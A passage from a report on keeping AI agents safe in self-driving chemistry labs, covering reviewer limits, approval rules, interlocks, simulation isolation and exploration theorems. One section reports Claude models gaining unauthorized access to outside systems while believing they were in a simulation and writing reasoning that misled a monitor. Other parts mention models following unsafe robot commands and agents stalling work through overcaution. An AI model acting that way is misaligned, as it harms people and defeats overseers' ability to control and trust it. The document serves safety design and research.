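Agents can also influence later experiments by leaving notes for other agents. In VERID's third test, an agent wrote down what it had learned about the camera and the pipettes, and another agent used the notes in the next experiment. When the agents could look at results partway through, the error score fell from 307 to 58. When they had to commit to the whole experiment at once, it rose slightly, from 142 to 162. With so few runs, it's hard to know how much the notes contributed. Still, a laboratory should treat such notes like a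 change to its software, particularly if they contain limits. For the invented reaction, a note saying that 1.0 mol/L "ran without problems" would be true as long as the cooling worked, but relying on it would be dangerous because the cooling could fail.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Human approval is most useful for problems that are visible in the plan and that need knowledge the software lacks. A chemist would probably question a solvent that boils at 80 °C. Other problems are difficult or impossible to see in a written protocol:

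| Problem | Would a reviewer see it in the plan? | Better protection |
|---|---|---|
| A new solvent with a low boiling point | Probably, if the software highlights the change | A chemist's approval |
| 1.2 mol/L at a starting temperature of 100 °C | Only by doing the arithmetic | The peak-temperature formula |
| Eight tips that are 0.8 mm too wide for a trough | Almost certainly not | Simulation |
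| The wrong bottle in the right place | No | A check by someone in the room |
| A stirrer that stops during the run | No | An interlock |

The LC-MS agent's approval card shows the reviewer the wells, the goal, the budget and the method, which is enough for measurements. For the invented reaction, the card should also show the solvent, the total volume, the predicted peak temperature and every difference from the last approved plan. Without the list of differences, reviewers would have to find one changed word in several pages of familiar text.

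A reviewer without training in chemistry may not notice that a plan comes close to a safety limit. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists unclear instructions alongside contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biology experiments. A reviewer who reads "add the reagent slowly" may imagine 30 minutes when the agent's code will add it in 30 seconds, so the card should show the numbers that the equipment will use.

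### When plans arrive faster than people can read them

Agents can plan much faster than people. In the catalyst campaign that Möller and colleagues describe, people spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. The agent needed about an hour, or roughly 23 seconds each. If a person takes anywhere near 13 minutes to check a plan, the queue of unchecked plans will keep growing.

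In larger campaigns, a person cannot read every recipe. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 protein-making mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day. Reading those recipes at two minutes each would take 20 hours a day.

Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless plans will also start to approve them by habit, much as staff ignore an alarm that is usually false. Suppose a chemistry campaign of the same size contained one dangerous plan in every 1,000, or 36. If reviewers missed one in ten, the rate HSE assumes for operators responding to alarms, about four dangerous experiments would run. An independent interlock that failed 1 time in 100 would reduce the expected number of accidents to about 0.04, if it could stop that kind of accident.

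The laboratory can measure how often its reviewers miss dangerous plans by occasionally adding one to the queue, locked so that it can't run. A reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. Most laboratories won't plant that many, but even ten would reveal a reviewer who approves everything.

The more practical solution is to approve limits for a group of experiments and save human attention for the exceptions. The protein project ran in six rounds, so a person could have approved the ingredients and maximum amounts for each round without reading thousands of recipes. For the invented reaction, the rules might look like this:

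| What the agent proposes | What happens |
|---|---|
| A new concentration that meets T₀ + 50c ≤ 101, with the same solvent, vessel and procedure | It runs without further approval |
| A second addition of reagent | The software recalculates the peak temperature from everything in the vessel |
| A different heater | It waits until someone confirms that the interlock works on that heater |
| A new chemical or a larger vessel | It waits for a new hazard analysis and a chemist's approval |
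| A higher temperature limit | It waits for approval by someone who is not responsible for the yield |

Ordinary software should sort the proposals into these rows by comparing them with the approved plan. If the agent did the sorting, it could describe a new solvent as a small improvement and skip the review. Anything the software can't classify should go to a person.

Approval should also apply only to the exact plan the person saw. PUDA can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the project's records. A laboratory could store this code with each approval and refuse to run a plan whose code no longer matches. This check would also have exposed the budget change in Toronto.

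If nobody is available, the plan should wait. A new experiment can wait overnight without risk, but a reaction already under way may need attention sooner. The agent's plan should therefore include approved instructions for cooling the vessel and holding it safely until someone answers, and the laboratory should check that these instructions work before the run starts.

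## Whether the guarantees extend to general research agents

The approval rules for the invented reaction treat a new chemical or a different heater as an exception that a person must approve. A general research agent makes such changes as a normal part of its work. Some agents also build equipment and write the software that controls it.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Toronto that starts from a scientific goal, photographs of a laboratory and a list of its devices. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build a digital twin and work out what the laboratory can't yet do. They then develop the missing abilities in the twin and, with a user's approval, on real equipment. The agents wrote a new interface for controlling a robot arm's joints, worked out how a robot could load samples into an instrument whose drawer was meant for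 human hands, and designed, printed and installed a plastic vial holder.

In its main experiment, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. A pipetting robot carried out 236 commands to fill a 96-well plate, and a robot arm then moved the plate between instruments in 19 stages. A person approved the plan, and people mixed the stock solutions by hand.

The guarantees in earlier sections rely on six premises:

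- The list of settings is fixed.
- At least one setting is known to be safe.
- The laboratory can measure the hazards.
- Similar settings behave similarly.
- The laboratory stays the same.
- The agent can act only through the channel that the software checks.

### New reagents and movements

In the quantum-dot experiment, the recipes still came from a fixed list of 48 combinations of acidity and two ingredient ratios. But the agents had extended the list of things the machines could do, so the first premise held for the chemicals but not for the movements.

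If an agent picks its own reagents, the premise fails for chemicals too. SafeOpt can certify only settings on its list, and it has no estimate of the safety margin for a reagent that isn't on it. A laboratory can restore the premise by restricting the agent to an approved stock of reagents. With 20 reagents, chemists would have to check 190 pairs for dangerous reactions, which is feasible. But there are 1,140 groups of three, so the laboratory may also have to limit how many reagents one recipe can combine.

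This restriction can rule out useful discoveries. AutoDNA's agents improved their method partly by adding a detergent, which an approved list without detergents would have prevented. More generally, Canty writes in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* that the strict specifications automation needs to work reliably in familiar areas limit the flexibility autonomous systems need in new ones.

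A safe start is easier to find for movements than for chemicals. A robot arm can move slowly, stop when its force sensor registers contact, and back away. The agents in the self-building laboratory learned delicate placements this way. They also tested how liquid moves through the tubing of RoboChem-Flex, a flow-chemistry robot, using plain acetonitrile and keeping the lamp off. An operator still had to help them work out how deep a needle should go into a vial on that robot, because the cameras couldn't show it.

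A robot can try a new movement slowly first, but a new reagent has no equivalent. A weak mixture is usually safer than a strong one, but SafeOpt's theorem needs a starting recipe that is definitely safe. A chemist can meet this requirement by testing a few milligrams first. If each test took half a day, one chemist could clear two reagents a day, and an agent that proposed ten a day would build up a long queue. While it waited, the agent could work with reagents that had already passed.

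### Unmeasured hazards and unpredictable code

An agent can respond only to what the instruments report. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell success from failure.

A new reaction can also create a hazard that no sensor in the room detects. Suppose the agent replaces the reagent in the invented reaction with one that gives off a toxic gas. Both temperature probes could read 60 °C throughout. The premise that hazards are measurable is therefore weaker for a general agent, though it doesn't fail completely. The laboratory can approve only reagents whose hazards its sensors can detect, and restrict the others to tiny amounts inside an enclosure. Research on reactions with unusual by-products would then have to wait for a suitable detector.

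The premise that similar settings behave similarly fails outright for programs, because swapping two lines of code can start a pump before the stirrer.

The self-building laboratory has a partial remedy. Once an agent has found a procedure that works, it writes the procedure as a fixed Python script with sensor checks and recovery steps, then tests the script repeatedly. The script then normally runs without the language model. Bai and colleagues did this because the agent was too slow for chemical work, but it also helps with safety, because SafeOpt can tune a fixed script with two adjustable numbers, such as a pump rate and the length of a pause.

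Their tests on RoboChem-Flex suggest that liquid transport is regular enough for this. In 12 new tests of 5 to 10 minutes each, their model predicted when the liquid would pass a sensor to within 1.4 seconds. But these tests used only acetonitrile. A reaction that released gas inside the tubing would push the liquid along faster, so the laboratory would have to measure again.

An agent running a fixed script can't rewrite steps as it goes. The Toronto design lets it rewrite them when conditions depart from those the script covers, which is when past results are least reliable. This is reasonable if a plate is slightly out of place. With a hot reaction, the departure should trigger the approved safe stop, and the agent should write new code only after the vessel has cooled.

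### A laboratory that keeps changing

TVSafeOpt can allow for gradual drift if someone sets a limit on how fast conditions change, but a new tool changes them all at once. The printed vial holder, for example, worked well in a one-minute stirring test, but its material, polylactic acid, begins to soften at about 60 °C. The invented reaction runs at that temperature, so the holder could sag and tip the vial. The digital twin would still show the vial upright unless someone had modeled the softening.

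A laboratory can restore this premise by allowing no changes during a campaign. Before the quantum-dot run, the system recorded a hash of the pipetting program, and the software between the agent and the robot would have rejected an altered version. But a hash can't detect that someone has moved a plate or refilled a bottle with the wrong solution. A ban on changes also prevents an agent from repairing a poor tool until the campaign ends.

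Between campaigns, each addition calls for some of the earlier checks again:

| What the agent adds or changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A reagent or solvent | The hazard analysis, the heat of reaction, the temperature and pressure limits, and the safe starting recipe |
| A robot skill | The path in the simulator, slow trials with an empty vial and then with solvent, and a stop halfway through the movement |
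| A control interface | The permitted range for each command, the device's own protections, and whether the command checker and emergency stop still reach it |
| A part, or the position of equipment | The twin's dimensions against the real room, the part's resistance to heat and solvent, and whether each probe and interlock acts on the right vessel |
| The twin or the safety rules | Every dangerous command that the old version refused |
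| The AI model behind the agent | The agent's behaviour on the equipment, without reagents |

Bai and colleagues agree that a skill needs new validation when equipment or layout changes, and that another laboratory must do its own checks before using it. This extra work is small for a laboratory that adds a tool every month, but one that adds a tool every day could spend most of its time on checks, which would cancel much of the benefit of having agents build the tools. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much human effort their system saves.

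### Ways around the checks

In the self-building laboratory, all physical commands pass through guardrails that include speed limits and stops triggered by force sensors. A person can also halt everything from a separate interface. Bai and colleagues warn against relying on the AI model to refuse unsafe instructions, because GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions in tests on real robots.

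Another agent uses the twin to look for dangerous situations and generate more guardrails. This is a good way to find hazards that people have missed, but the agents also built the twin. If the twin shows a shelf 5 cm from its real position, the planned path and the collision check will be wrong in the same way.

*JARVIS* (2026) describes a clearer separation between the agent and execution in a system that designs, builds and tests circuit boards. The agent writes programs and builds the twin, while a separate layer runs the programs on the machines, enforces the safety limits and logs every action. A speed limit in that layer can work even if the twin is wrong. For the invented reaction, the 80 °C interlock is even better because it depends on neither the twin nor the laboratory's computer.

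A general agent may also be able to act in ways that an equipment checker does not monitor. It could order chemicals, send an experiment to a cloud laboratory, or ask a technician to swap a bottle. The guarantees assume that the agent acts only through the checked channel, and this assumption fails if the agent has open internet access.

The laboratory can restore the guarantee by connecting the agent only to the command checker and a local copy of the scientific literature. Technicians should act on the agent's requests only after the same approval that a command needs. The agent would then miss the newest papers and need a person's help to use an instrument elsewhere, but this would limit its research much less than a restricted list of reagents would.

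### When a simulation turns out to be real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suggests that models may be biased towards concluding that their surroundings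 are simulated because much of their training takes place in simulations.

The model's explanations could also mislead an AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A laboratory should therefore have someone judge an agent's commands before reading the agent's reasons for them.

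These incidents are weak evidence about how often a chemistry agent would misbehave. In the tests, the models were asked to carry out cyberattacks with the usual safeguards off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Two newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

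The incidents do suggest that a dry run, in which an agent rehearses an experiment without real chemicals, can go wrong even if the agent behaves sensibly. For example, an agent might reasonably try 2 mol/L of reagent at 60 °C in a simulation. If that command reached the real pump, a cooling failure could cause runaway heating.

In the self-building laboratory, simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, and the network address determines whether a command goes to a simulated or real device. Agents can therefore test code in simulation and then run it unchanged on the real devices, but a wrong address could cause code meant for simulation to run on real equipment.

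Telling the agent that a run is simulated is therefore not enough. The separation has to be physical or enforced by something outside the agent's control. The dry-run computer could use a network with no connection to the instruments, or login details that the instruments reject. For the invented reaction, a key switch could cut power to the heater and pump. Before each dry run, someone could send a harmless command, such as turning on an indicator light, and confirm that nothing in the room responds. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

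### Why an agent can't explore everything safely

Most of these restrictions prevent the agent from making some discoveries. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a general agent can't stay safe in a dangerous world without missing some discoveries.

At each step, their agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its behaviour after a history h is its expected future reward, with a weight γ for each step:

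V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …]

Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onward, so the value can't exceed 1. Let V* be the best value possible from the agent's present position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

An agent can meet this standard even after destroying its laboratory, as long as it then does as well as any agent could from that point.

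The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings almost the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose any plan that a program could carry out, and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. For example, the plan could be to heat the mixture to 120 °C whenever the vessel is full.
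2. Suppose the agent tries this plan ten times and never again.
3. Imagine a second world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which an eleventh try brings the maximum reward forever. A program could describe this world, and the agent has no evidence against it.
4. In that world, the best possible value is 1, but the agent's value stays below 1 because it never makes the eleventh try. The gap doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.
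5. The same argument works for any finite number of tries. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every such plan, without end.
6. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The theorem covers any event, not just destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or eventually moves beyond the agent's reach. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because in the real world this would usually mean it had lost most of its abilities. They prove a similar result for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average.

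The theorem concerns endless exploration, and real campaigns end, so it doesn't predict that a real laboratory will explode. Nobody has shown that any language-model agent is asymptotically optimal, either. SafeOpt avoids the problem because it guarantees only the best setting it can reach safely. A laboratory can also make an event physically impossible in advance. If the room never contains enough reagent to burst the vessel, the agent can't burst it however much it explores, and the agent can still do useful work.

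An agent can also stop exploring because the likely gain is too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, another try would lower it to 0.46 or less, so the agent never tries that action again. It may therefore miss a better reward, which is why it isn't asymptotically optimal.

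For a laboratory, the theorem means that no agent can be guaranteed both to find the best result in every possible world and to avoid a disaster it is still able to cause, so people have to decide which discoveries to give up.

Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let a mentor choose the actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated world with traps, it did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

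A chemist could play this role by choosing the first experiments with each new reagent, but the agent would then learn only from what the chemist was willing to try. Mentee is also an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, so its theorem doesn't apply to a real language model that asks for help.

### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a mathematical check on what an AI system does. The check has three parts:

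- a world model, which describes what the system's outputs could do to its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the model

The guarantee can be a proof that no violation will occur or an upper limit on its probability. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the danger.

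The invented reaction is a small example of this. Suppose the chemists know only that the peak temperature rises by at most 60 K for each mol/L. The world model is then that the peak is at most T₀ + 60c, the specification is that the peak must not exceed 101 °C, and the verifier checks this with one line of arithmetic. When T₀ is 60 °C, it accepts concentrations up to 0.68 mol/L, although recipes are actually safe up to 0.82. The check is the same whether a simple optimizer or GPT-6 Astra proposed the recipe.

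The guarantees are harder to extend when the agent proposes a solvent that the model doesn't cover. A verifier that rejects such proposals keeps its guarantee but also blocks much of the new chemistry that researchers want the agent to find. If someone guesses the missing values so that the verifier can accept a proposal, the guarantee depends on how accurate those guesses are.

Critics doubt that good enough models are possible. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens the biological modelling that some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic's point that engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander but not the landing itself. Similarly, a proof about T2's intended reaction would not have covered the second reaction.

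The same reply argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. It may be possible to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The reply also recommends comparing the model with measurements during the run and switching to a cautious backup controller if they disagree.

Another proposal is to check only a short time ahead. The software predicts the next two steps and hands control to the backup if they would leave the system in a state from which the backup couldn't recover it. In the invented reaction, full cooling can hold the mixture at 101 °C only if the vessel contains no more than about 0.41 mol/L of unreacted reagent. Suppose it contains 0.35 mol/L and each dose adds 0.04 mol/L. If the reagent reacts slowly, two more doses would bring it to 0.43 mol/L, so the backup should stop the pump now. This prevents a dangerous build-up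 without a proof about the whole recipe, but it relies on the cooling and on a good estimate of the unreacted reagent.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful cautious models are feasible "risible". The commenter supports monitoring during a run, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. This seems wrong, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful if something checks the model. Cautious models of heat do exist, as the example shows. The critics have a stronger case about mixtures whose products nobody can predict. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* itself says the approach best suits areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour.

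Another concern is that a very capable AI could hide something harmful in a plan that passes every check. The proposed solution is to prove that only one plan meets the requirements, so that the AI can only give that plan or none. This would rarely work in a chemistry campaign, where thousands of recipes may satisfy the same limits.

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme to develop these ideas at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA (2025) announced that it would stop investing in specialized AI systems for the programme because general models had improved faster than expected. The programme now concentrates on tools that help groups of AI agents produce software and designs with mathematical proofs. Under its revised plan, ARIA is still studying how to formally model more kinds of system, which critics consider the hardest part. ARIA says that success will depend on showing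 that its "gatekeeper" AI works in a safety-critical field. There appears to be no published demonstration in a chemistry laboratory.

### Fixed limits, safe planners or human direction

Researchers disagree about what a laboratory should rely on when it uses such an agent. *Safe-SDL* argues that the laboratory's design should enforce safety, so that safety doesn't depend on whether the AI's plans are correct. This works well when a limit acts directly on the hazard. For example, if the maximum is 5 grams and the shield is designed for that amount, the AI's abilities and intentions make little difference to the hazard.

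A general agent can create a hazard by combining steps that are each within the limits. Suppose it runs 50 experiments of 5 grams and pours all the products into one waste bottle, which then holds 250 grams. At 2,000 kJ/kg, the ESCIS figure for a highly energetic decomposition, the bottle could release 500 kJ, compared with 10 kJ for the product of one experiment. Each experiment would stay within a limit on the reaction vessel, so the laboratory also needs limits on the waste bottle and on the total amount in the room. Limits on heat and quantity also don't protect people from a product that is poisonous in tiny amounts or a pathogen that multiplies.

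Others want guarantees about the AI system itself. *Provably Safe AI* argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Anthropic also wants its models to behave well when other protections fail. Such behaviour would help with hazards that no fixed limit covers, but nobody can yet say how often a general agent will choose a dangerous experiment. The 30% in Anthropic's replication comes from a test designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it can't be used as a failure rate for chemistry. A laboratory should welcome good behaviour from an agent but not count it as a measured reduction in risk.

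The most cautious position is to keep high-hazard work under human direction. A chemist would choose the reagents and quantities, and the agent could still search the literature, suggest experiments and analyse the results. Tobias and Wahab call for "ultimate human accountability", which is weaker because a person can be accountable for a plan they have never read.

Bai and colleagues say that agents work too fast for people to inspect every action. During development, some of their agents acted on assumptions they should have checked, and others were so cautious that they held up the work. When agents disagreed, they sometimes repeated the same exchanges until a person stepped in.

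The time needed for checks is less of a problem if only a few experiments are highly hazardous. If 1% of 600 daily plans involve a serious hazard, checking those six at 13 minutes each would take 78 minutes a day. However, research on explosives, toxic gases or pathogens would advance at a human pace.

People can also miss hazards, as T2's owners did, so high-hazard work needs quantity limits, an independent interlock and a shield even when an expert chooses every experiment.
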